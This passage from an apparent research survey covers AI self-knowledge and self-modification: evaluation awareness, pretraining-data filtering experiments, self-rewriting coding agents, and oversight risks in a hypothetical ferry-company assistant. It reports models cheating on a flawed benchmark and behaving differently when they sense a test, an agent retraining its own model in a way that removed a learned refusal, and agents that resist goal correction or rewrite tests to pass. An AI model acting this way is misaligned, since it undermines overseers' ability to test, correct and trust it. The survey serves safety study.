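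Here the information affected the model's choices. The model may have explicitly thought something like "I am being tested", or it may have learned in training to be careful after sentences of that sort. Either would make the test misleading, so the difference hardly matters for safety. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed benchmark task that nobody had set up as a trap, so its good record on honeypots did not extend to every kind of test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

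*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews experiments in which researchers directly raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. This changed behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

### Training without discussion of AI

Text about AI is one source of a model's self-knowledge, so researchers can remove it from the training data and see what the model loses. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly.

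They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist caught 9.3% of the main training text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

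After identical assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of ability and the unfiltered model averaged 0.49. They scored the same on a broad knowledge exam and on school mathematics. The filtered model scored 0.01 or 0.02 lower on four other tests and 0.05 lower on one about the letters within words. Each model was trained only once, so some or all of these gaps may be due to chance.

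A small model apparently loses little general ability when text about AI is filtered out of its training data, but this doesn't show what it would lose without self-knowledge. The filter was designed to keep basic facts about AI, and the assistant training added about two million conversations, from which the model could have learned its role. The seven tests also require little self-knowledge, since a model can solve a school mathematics problem without knowing that it is a language model.

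The experiment provides more evidence about behaviour. Before the assistant training, Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. One action was good behaviour, and the other would help a system that had its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Questions that the artificial documents covered | Other questions |
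|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the bad choice half the time, so 45% is not evidence of a strong tendency to misbehave. The differences between models are more informative. Third-person descriptions of AI systems changed the models' choices once the prompt had told them that they were AI, much as the amnesiac Brad Pitt acts on the newspaper story only after he suspects that it is about him.

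These results also bear on whether a system is safest when it knows nothing about AI. Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices, but adding examples of AI behaving well reduced them much further. Tice and colleagues point out that these examples often describe an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data included almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations. The advantage lasted through assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

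All of this concerns short questions with two answer choices. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size can't carry out the long tasks where a tendency to deceive or seek power would do real damage.

### Models trained only on old text

A more drastic way to remove discussion of AI is to train a model only on text that predates it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several models trained this way. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The text comes from scans of paper documents. Talkie's makers used older scanning software because the newest kind relies on AI and can insert modern facts into old pages.

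A model with a training cutoff of 1930 can still learn some ideas about artificial minds, because Karel Čapek's play about robots, *R.U.R.*, was available in English from 1923. The training data for TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), ends a decade before 1923.

TypewriterLM's developers tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after 1913 would suggest that modern text had leaked into the training data. They also measured how well the model predicted descriptions of each event, and its errors began to grow around the cutoff, as expected. The historical models mostly respected their cutoffs, but the developers warn that the test cannot rule out leaks. A model may know about an event of 1850 only because a modern article about it got into the training data.

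Removing self-knowledge would be at least as hard to verify. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well either. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that a modern model instructed to act as if its knowledge ended earlier still uses later knowledge, especially when that knowledge relates only indirectly to the question. A prompt telling a model that it has no concept of itself would probably have the same weakness.

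A base model trained only on text up to 1913 has no descriptions of language models to apply to itself. If that text is fixed, its training also never includes its own outputs. It may be the closest anyone has come to building Byrnes's self-unaware predictor, although a test of its historical knowledge can't confirm that. It is also poor evidence of what a model loses without self-knowledge, because it lacks knowledge of antibiotics, computers and everything else since 1913 as well. If it fails at programming, the missing century of knowledge is enough to explain the failure.

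To turn such a model into an assistant, developers have to train it on dialogues, which may describe what it is or imply that it is a person living in 1913.

### A hurricane forecaster

Some systems with no evident self-model are already among the best in their field. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) published results in *Nature* for WeatherNext, an AI model that predicts a tropical cyclone's path, strength and wind structure. Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that normally takes about a decade.

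Forecasting the weather doesn't require a model to represent itself, so WeatherNext is good evidence that a system can reach state-of-the-art accuracy at a narrow task without self-awareness. Byrnes, Drexler and McCarthy would all have expected this.

Forecasting is only part of protecting a coast. Human forecasters still have to judge how far to trust the model and when to issue a warning. The model doesn't need to represent its own limits because the forecasters know them. A system that managed the whole emergency would have to allow for its own effects, because a warning can fill the roads with cars and a false alarm can make people ignore the next warning. It would also have to monitor whether its sensors and communications were still working. WeatherNext's success isn't evidence either way about whether a system could do that job without a self-model.

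### An experiment that would remove only self-knowledge

No published experiment appears to have removed self-knowledge while leaving everything else intact. Filtering training data removes facts about AI, training only on historical text removes a century of other knowledge, and a hurricane model never had general abilities. A cleaner experiment would vary facts about AI separately from the information that those facts apply to the model.

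| | Training never links AI to the model | Training tells the model what it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Little text about AI** | Ignorant predictor | Assistant that knows little beyond its role |
| **Ordinary text about AI** | The oracle in Mexico | Ordinary assistant |

The most useful comparison in the proposed experiment is between the two models trained on ordinary text. Both would learn how developers build and test language models, but only the ordinary assistant would learn that this information applies to itself.

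1. Researchers train both models on the same text and then on the same tasks. For the oracle, they rewrite every example impersonally, so that it learns to answer "The capital is Paris" but never "As an AI assistant, I can tell you that the capital is Paris."
2. They check that the link is missing by testing whether the oracle recognises its own tests, predicts its own behaviour and detects injected concepts. If it still does these things, the removal has failed.
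3. They compare the two models on tasks that depend increasingly on the system's own condition, from translation, through hard questions that it may decline, to programming projects lasting several days.
4. They give the oracle a separate monitor with a log of its past successes and failures, and repeat the comparison.

Researchers would need to train each model several times to separate real differences from chance. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are commonly used to train AI. Five runs of all four models in the table would take about 400,000 chip-hours, and models large enough for the programming projects would need far more.

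If the oracle performed as well as the assistant even on the long projects, McCarthy's case for self-knowledge would look much weaker. If it did worse alone but matched the assistant with the monitor's help, useful systems would need self-knowledge somewhere, though not in the model itself. The researchers should also repeat the checks in step 2 during any reward training on long projects. If the oracle began to recognise its own tests and predict its own failures although no example had told it what it was, that would be direct evidence that becoming competent produces self-knowledge.

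## Whether AI improves through systems that modify themselves

AI systems already help improve AI, but only some do so by modifying themselves. Genewein and colleagues classify recursive improvement by what gets better: the design of AI systems, the data and knowledge they can use, or the way many systems work together.

Design covers code, network structure, training methods and chips. Genewein and colleagues compare it to genes, because it limits how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power. Data and knowledge work more like human culture. One system uses computing time to produce a proof, a software tool or a set of solved problems, and other systems reuse the result instead of repeating the work. DeepMind's AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, improved this way by playing against itself, while its design stayed the same. Organisation improves when systems specialise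 and the resources they save support further specialists. Einstein, for example, could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had owned every earlier textbook.

Each kind of improvement can happen with or without self-modification.

| What improves | A system changes itself | Someone or something else makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A coding agent rewrites its own scaffold | A model designs a better chip for later models |
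| Data and knowledge | A model trains on text it has written | A model's solutions become training data for its successor |
| Organisation | A team of agents reassigns its own jobs | Developers divide a job among specialised agents |

Genewein and colleagues call all of this "recursive self-improvement", where "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. They also consider specialisation in today's AI teams superficial, because the teams gain mostly from working in parallel. Most of the useful evidence concerns design and data.

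### A machine that must prove each change

The Gödel machine sets the strictest standard for self-modification. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it would work.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and another program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own starting code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and how to score its success.
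2. The search program produces possible rewrites of the machine's code, each with an attempted proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.
3. When a proof succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the search program.

Let *u* be the total reward that the machine expects over the rest of its life. A rewrite is worthwhile if

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present code and go on searching).

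The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite that the search might find later. A rewrite that saved an hour but stopped the machine from finding one that saved a hundred would fail the test. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available to it, as long as the axioms are consistent. The machine may change its goal, but only if the new goal scores better by the old one. In theory, this provides the reflective stability Yudkowsky wanted.

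Such a machine would need a great deal of self-knowledge, because its axioms include a complete description of its starting code. It would also be very hard to use. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

A more practical obstacle is that the value of a change usually depends on facts that nobody can write down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require a theory of how a network with billions of weights will respond to it.

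The search could also take too long. Schmidhuber's initial method gives each proof-writing program a share of the available time that shrinks with the program's length. With 16 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁴ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10²⁷ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30 years.

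Schmidhuber replies that some proofs should be easy. The machine only has to show that a rewrite beats the alternative, not calculate its exact value. For example, doubling the speed of one part of the proof search could clearly be worth the moment the change takes. He also lets the search reuse earlier successful proofs. But these improvements are very different from the ones developers most want, such as the ability to write better software.

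### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but judges each rewrite by experiment.

1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains one simple agent. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
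3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, then on more if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive.

In the third step, the agent could treat the proposal like any other programming job, without recognising the code as its own. This type of self-modification may therefore not require self-locating knowledge.

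Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best one.

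Selection probably exaggerates some of these gains, because picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours agents that were lucky on those tasks. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose to 38.0%, more than seven points higher than on the full benchmark. But an agent that evolved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, so much of its gain was general.

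In a control experiment, the original agent made every edit, even after better agents had been produced. Scores rose at first but quickly levelled off, which is good evidence that self-modification contributed something a fixed editor did not. Keeping an archive of earlier versions was also important, because when the system built only on its latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

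The language models' weights never changed, and the agents could not edit the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this for later because of the resources it would require. Even without this training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

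A good programmer may be a poor improver of programmers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own test score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do. Their system, first released in 2025, instead scores an agent together with all its descendants:

family score = tasks solved by the family / tasks attempted by the family.

Suppose agent A solves 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 28 of 40. A has the better individual score, but B's family has the better combined score, at 32/50 (64%) compared with 16/50 (32%) for A's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to choose B as the next parent. It also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, so it wastes less time on agents that keep failing.

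Starting from the same agent, the new method reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin method. That two-task difference could easily be chance. The difference in processor time is more convincing, because the new method used 517 hours and the Darwin method used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On Polyglot it rose from 20.3% to 30.5%.

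The language models' weights stayed fixed here too, as did the tests and the search rules. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* says the edits change how the model operates rather than what it knows.

In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 made the edits, while the agents took the tests with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The scaffold belongs to one continuous line of agents, but one model improves it and a different model uses it. This looks much like a developer using a strong model to build a product around a cheaper one.

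Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of their family measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters and that proofs use no resources. Real use breaks all of these assumptions, so the theorem shows why the measure is sensible, but Schmidhuber's guarantee does not apply to the working system.

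### Letting the evaluator improve

Both systems depend on a fixed test, and improvement stalls once the agents have learned everything the test can detect. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, doctoral student Alex Iacob describes the test as a ceiling that an agent cannot climb past.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried to raise the limit on self-improvement by evolving the evaluators along with the agents. In their programming experiments, an AI reviewer grades each coding agent's work alongside the usual tests.

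1. For a set period, one reviewer stays frozen and grades every coding agent.
2. Meanwhile the system evolves rival reviewers and scores them on a fixed collection of code changes already marked as accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it scores higher on that collection. The system then deletes the grades that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never mixes two standards.

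The resulting agent, which used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, solved 82.1% of the tasks that the search had not used from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. An agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, and the unmodified model in a standard scaffold solved 68.8%. The model's weights, the marked examples and the code that ran the search stayed fixed, so the evaluator could improve, but only according to a standard that the agents could not change.

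This matters most for work that has no automatic test. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from the fixed-evaluator search. But individual reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of the best agent's papers, and no human reviewed them. This shows that the agent became better at satisfying AI reviewers, which is weak evidence of better science.

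The experiments also exposed a bias toward AI-written papers in the evaluators. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates but was less accurate overall than the lenient one.

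The evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 points on mathematics Olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed for such problems. However, it earned full marks on 48% of attempts, while the human-designed system did so on 55%. The evolved prover's lead in average score also disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that their own method had produced.

Other projects let agents edit even more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that HyperAgents and Gödel Agent can change the procedure they use to make changes. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a job.

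### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025 as *Self-Adapting Language Models*, changes a language model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. An ordinary training algorithm then updates the weights using this text. The researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and they train the model to write more self-edits like those that led to good answers.

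The model answered 47.0% of such questions correctly after training on its self-edits, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised the score to 46.3%. Good training text therefore helped about equally whether the model wrote it or another model supplied it. SEAL's advantage is that it taught a small model to write training text as useful as GPT-4.1's.

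The training algorithm and the rule for rewarding self-edits stayed fixed. Repeated updates made the model forget passages it had learned earlier, which would be a serious problem for a system that kept changing its own weights during use.

### Better AI from systems that stay the same

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a loop much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it evolves a separate program rather than the agent itself. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scorer runs each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further edits. According to Genewein and colleagues, its results include faster methods of multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits.

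One of AlphaEvolve's programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models therefore helped train later Gemini models without changing their own weights or scaffold. This is recursive improvement without self-modification, though a 1% gain is far too small to cause rapid acceleration by itself.

AI now helps with far more of the research process than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks the agents completed without human help.

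| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that monitors a training run is helping to make a different model, so these tasks need not involve self-modification. According to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

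METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests public models on tasks whose length is measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours.

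Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing between research directions.

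According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

If the pace has doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI's added help accounts for more than a quarter of the present pace. At the low end of the range, that share is a little over a tenth. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

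### How much progress came from self-modification

In experiments with self-editing agents, researchers ran some of the edited scaffolds with more than one model or setting, which makes it possible to compare two sources of progress.

| Test and model | Original or standard scaffold | Self-edited scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
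| Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks, GPT-5 | not reported | 48.8% |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra at low effort | 68.8% | 82.1% |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra at high effort | 83.0% | 85.7% |

The first two rows, from Zhang and colleagues, are the most favourable to self-modification. A newer model did no better in the original scaffold but much better in the edited one. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, which left a lot of room for improvement.

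In the tests by Wang and colleagues, self-editing added 5.3 points on unseen tasks, and replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 added another 8.7. On DeepSWE, self-editing added 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort. A strong model with more time to think may already do much of what a better scaffold would help it do.

A rough comparison between the projects also shows how much developers contribute by training new models. Zhang and colleagues' starting agent solved 20% of its tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues took their starting agent from the same project, ran it with GPT-5 mini, and got 40% on a similar set of tasks before any self-modification. That 20-point difference is about two thirds of the 30 points that the Darwin Gödel Machine gained in two weeks of editing itself.

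Self-modification has substantially improved scaffolds, and the SEAL experiment shows that a model can write useful data for training its own weights. But the self-editing agents all ran on models that developers had trained. The much broader progress that OpenAI and METR measured also seems to come mainly from developers using AI to build new models. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two months it compared.

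Neither organisation reports the share due to self-modification separately, so nobody can put a reliable percentage on it. OpenAI's figures would also include gains from an agent that saves useful notes or writes itself a new tool. But the published results can be explained without a large contribution from self-modification, and the evidence so far fits Drexler's prediction that AI would speed up AI research mainly through separate development.

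### When a model writes most of its successor's code

Christiano doubted that it matters whether AI modifies itself or designs other AI, and he seems to be right as far as the speed of progress is concerned. Suppose that each time AI's ability doubles, the percentage rate at which research improves it also doubles. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes six, then three, and the total never exceeds 24 months. The calculation is the same whether each system rewrites itself or designs a replacement.

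Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to slow such growth long before it became infinite. Even AI systems that did research very quickly would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. The two claims are compatible because these limits may not be close yet.

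The difference still matters for control because, as Drexler pointed out, developers can test a fixed version before they release it. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours and automatically added it to its archive. If a product changed itself that often while in use, the version running in the afternoon might not be the one that passed a safety test that morning.

This advantage depends on people using the pause before release. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a week to the code that trains the next model, and people have time to read 100. The other 900 go in because they passed automatic tests, much as changes do in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If AI also writes the tests and interprets the results, the developers' approval may become a formality, even though no model has changed its own weights.

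For now, people contribute judgement that the models lack. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and even the Red Queen method needs trusted examples to keep its evaluators reliable. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible barriers to recursive improvement, which could stall or degenerate if evaluation does not keep up.

Fixing a model's weights keeps that model from changing, but doesn't prevent it from affecting its successor. If the model writes a subtle error into the program that selects its successor's training data, the successor learns from the wrong examples, even though the current model remains as its developers tested it.

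## How small upgrades add both properties to a deployed system

A company can end up with a self-aware, self-modifying AI system without deciding to build one, just by repeatedly fixing whatever is most inconvenient about the system it already has. For example, a ferry company's programmers might use an AI assistant to maintain the booking website. The assistant begins as a fixed model that answers questions, and the company then upgrades it six times.

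A real assistant would already have some information about itself from its training. To make clear what each upgrade adds, suppose that this one starts with none.

| Stage | What it learns about itself | What it can change in its later behaviour | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Nothing | Nothing | No change to approve |
| 2. Reports its confidence | How often it is right on each kind of question. Self-awareness first appears here. | Nothing | No change to approve |
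| 3. Uses tools and sees the results | Which events its own actions caused | Its next move in the same task | The company grants access, and a programmer approves each release |
| 4. Remembers its past actions | What it did before and how that turned out | How it handles similar tasks. Self-modification first appears here. | Usually nobody |
| 5. Writes its own standing instructions | Its job, its tools and its usual mistakes | How it handles every task | A programmer at first, later perhaps an automatic test |
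| 6. Updates its weights from its results | Its own habits, in a form that nobody can easily read | Almost anything it does | Whoever runs the training, going by test scores |
| 7. Helps to build its successor | Where it falls short of what the company needs | The next model's behaviour, but not its own | The developers, partly relying on tests the assistant wrote |

### From answers to actions

At first, a programmer pastes in an error message, and the assistant explains that the booking page fails when a surname contains an apostrophe. Some of its answers are wrong, so the programmers spend ten minutes checking each of the 100 they receive every week.

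Confidence reports reduce this checking. The developers score each new answer using a log of old answers that the programmers have marked right or wrong. If 70 of the week's answers score high enough to trust, the programmers save nearly 12 hours. The system is now self-aware in the functional sense, but only weakly, since a separate program could keep the log. The scores don't affect how the assistant will answer next week.

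The programmers then get tired of copying code back and forth, so they let the assistant edit a copy of the website, run the tests and read the results. It can try a fix, see two tests fail and try another. To do this, it must connect the failures with the edit it just made rather than with a colleague's change from an hour earlier, which is a practical form of self-locating knowledge. When the task ends, the assistant loses everything it found out.

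Commercial agents already have access to much more than a copy of a website. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the announcement. Dots can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

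### From memory to a new model

The ferry company's assistant still repeats its mistakes. Every Monday it runs the tests before starting the database they need, and takes 20 minutes to find out why they all failed. The developers give it a notebook that it keeps between tasks. It writes a note that on 3 March it ran the tests first and every one failed, so it should start the database first. The next Monday it reads the note and does so. The assistant has changed its own later behaviour by saving the note, so this is the first stage at which it modifies itself. The developers approved the notebook, but probably nobody approves each note.

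Several products work like this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents that learn what matters to a user and how the user likes things done. Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, keeps a memory between sessions and searches its own past conversations, according to the unofficial notes in CodeDocs Vault. It also writes skills, which are saved procedures for jobs such as releasing a new version of a program, and improves them as it uses them. None of this needs a new model, a point that Wang (2026) makes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*

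A note helps only if the assistant finds it, and on some Mondays the assistant doesn't find it. Standing instructions are part of every task, so the company lets the assistant propose lines for its own instruction file, which a programmer accepts or rejects. Each accepted line affects every later task and every copy of the assistant.

Programmers now treat this as ordinary good practice. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes coding agents that inspect a project and suggest creating such a file. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software, has a *Skill Improvement Mandate* for agents that work on one of its projects. An agent that gets a fact about the project wrong must check the source files and then correct its own skill file. Research agents also rewrite their scaffold code, as the previous section described. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding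 Agent* (Aitchison, 2025) raised its score on a set of software tasks from 17% to 53% by doing this.

After a year, the ferry company's instruction file contains 600 rules. Reading them adds to the cost of every request, and the assistant sometimes overlooks one. The developers start a monthly training run on the assistant's own successful fixes, so that the lessons are stored in its weights instead of the file. A programmer could read and delete a bad rule in the file, but nobody can find the same lesson among billions of weights, so people now approve each update based on its test scores.

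Researchers have built agents that learn this way. In *SIA-W*, an agent that could update both its weights and its scaffold scored 16 percentage points higher on a legal benchmark than one that could change only its scaffold.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) removed the training algorithm. A model with 27 billion weights received its own weights and its graded answers, worked out why it was failing and edited the weights directly. It tested its edits on practice problems and submitted only those that helped. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on problems it had never seen. Smaller models from one family either made no edit or broke themselves, so this ability seems to depend on how competent the model already is.

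Eventually the ferry company wants a better model. The assistant has the fullest record of the old model's failures, so it writes test tasks, selects training examples and compares the candidates. The Chinese company MiniMax did something similar with its coding model M2.7. According to Mentat's *The model that tuned itself*, an internal copy spent more than 100 rounds reading its own failure logs, rewriting the scaffold, and keeping or reversing each change, with no person involved. The copy did not change the weights, so it was not building its successor.

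### An upgrade that nobody ordered

None of these upgrades requires the assistant to want anything. People added them because they wanted less checking, fewer repeated mistakes and lower bills. The economic pressure to remove human reviewers, which Gwern described, would make some of the upgrades happen sooner.

A system can also skip stages. An assistant that has only tools can go straight to changing its weights if those tools can access them. The AI security company Irregular demonstrated this in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The same model powered a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got every test query wrong.

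Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, trained it further, and deployed the new version. Later copies of the agent also ran on that version.

Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix in its ordinary code. They proposed training more reliably than they completed it. In further experiments, an updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and an agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service that used the model.

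To modify itself, the agent only had to notice that the application's model gave wrong answers and that it could retrain that model. It did not need to recognise the model as its own. Withholding write access to the weights would therefore have prevented this self-modification, but withholding self-knowledge would not.

### When a rational agent would keep its goals

An assistant that can change itself might also change its goals. Omohundro expected a capable agent to prevent this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned his argument into a theorem and showed when it fails.

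In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and, along with it, the version of itself that will act next. It values a plan by its expected total score,

*V* = E[*u*(*h*₁) + *γu*(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*(*h*₃) + …],

where *u* is the agent's goal written as a score, *hₖ* is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

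The outcome depends on which goal the agent uses to score the future and whether it predicts that an edited version would act differently. Suppose the ferry company's assistant scores one point for each working fix. It has 100 jobs ahead and expects 80 of its fixes to work. It then finds it can edit its goal to award itself a point for every job, whether or not the fix works. The table leaves out *γ* and uses an assumed figure of only five working fixes for the edited assistant, which would have nothing left to gain from good work.

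| Type of agent | Value of no edit | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: scores the future by whatever goal it will have then | 80 | 100 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant: uses its present goal, but assumes that it will act as before | 80 | 80 | Might do either |
| Realistic: uses its present goal and predicts how the edited version would act | 80 | 5 | Leaves its goal alone |

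Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless edits. Let *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) be the value, by the original goal, of taking action *a* after history *h*, and let *πₜ* be the version of the agent in charge at step *t*. Then, for every history that the agent actually reaches,

*Q*₁(*h*, *πₜ*(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, *π*₁(*h*)).

If an edit would lead to worse actions as judged by the original goal, the agent would predict this and reject the edit, because it would value keeping its present version more. The next version reasons in the same way, so each later version acts as well as the first would have. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

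The theorem assumes that the agent starts out choosing perfectly and knows exactly what each edit will do. It also assumes that the agent's goals and predictions depend only on what happens in the world, not on which edits it has made. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a language model assistant, which has no explicit goal of this sort, makes plenty of mistakes, and can't foresee how a note will influence it six months later.

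Everitt and colleagues point out drawbacks even where the theorem applies. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also switch off its own exploration if trying new things lowers its expected score. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. For example, an assistant whose goal is to make all the tests pass might keep that goal and rewrite the tests.

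The ignorant agent matters most for the idea of useful AI without self-awareness. It can damage itself by accident because it doesn't represent how its edits will affect its later choices. A developer could produce this kind of agent by letting an assistant write its own instructions while trying to keep it from modelling itself. Better self-knowledge would reduce the risk of such accidents but, by the same theorem, might make the assistant harder to correct.

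### What happens to agents that edit themselves

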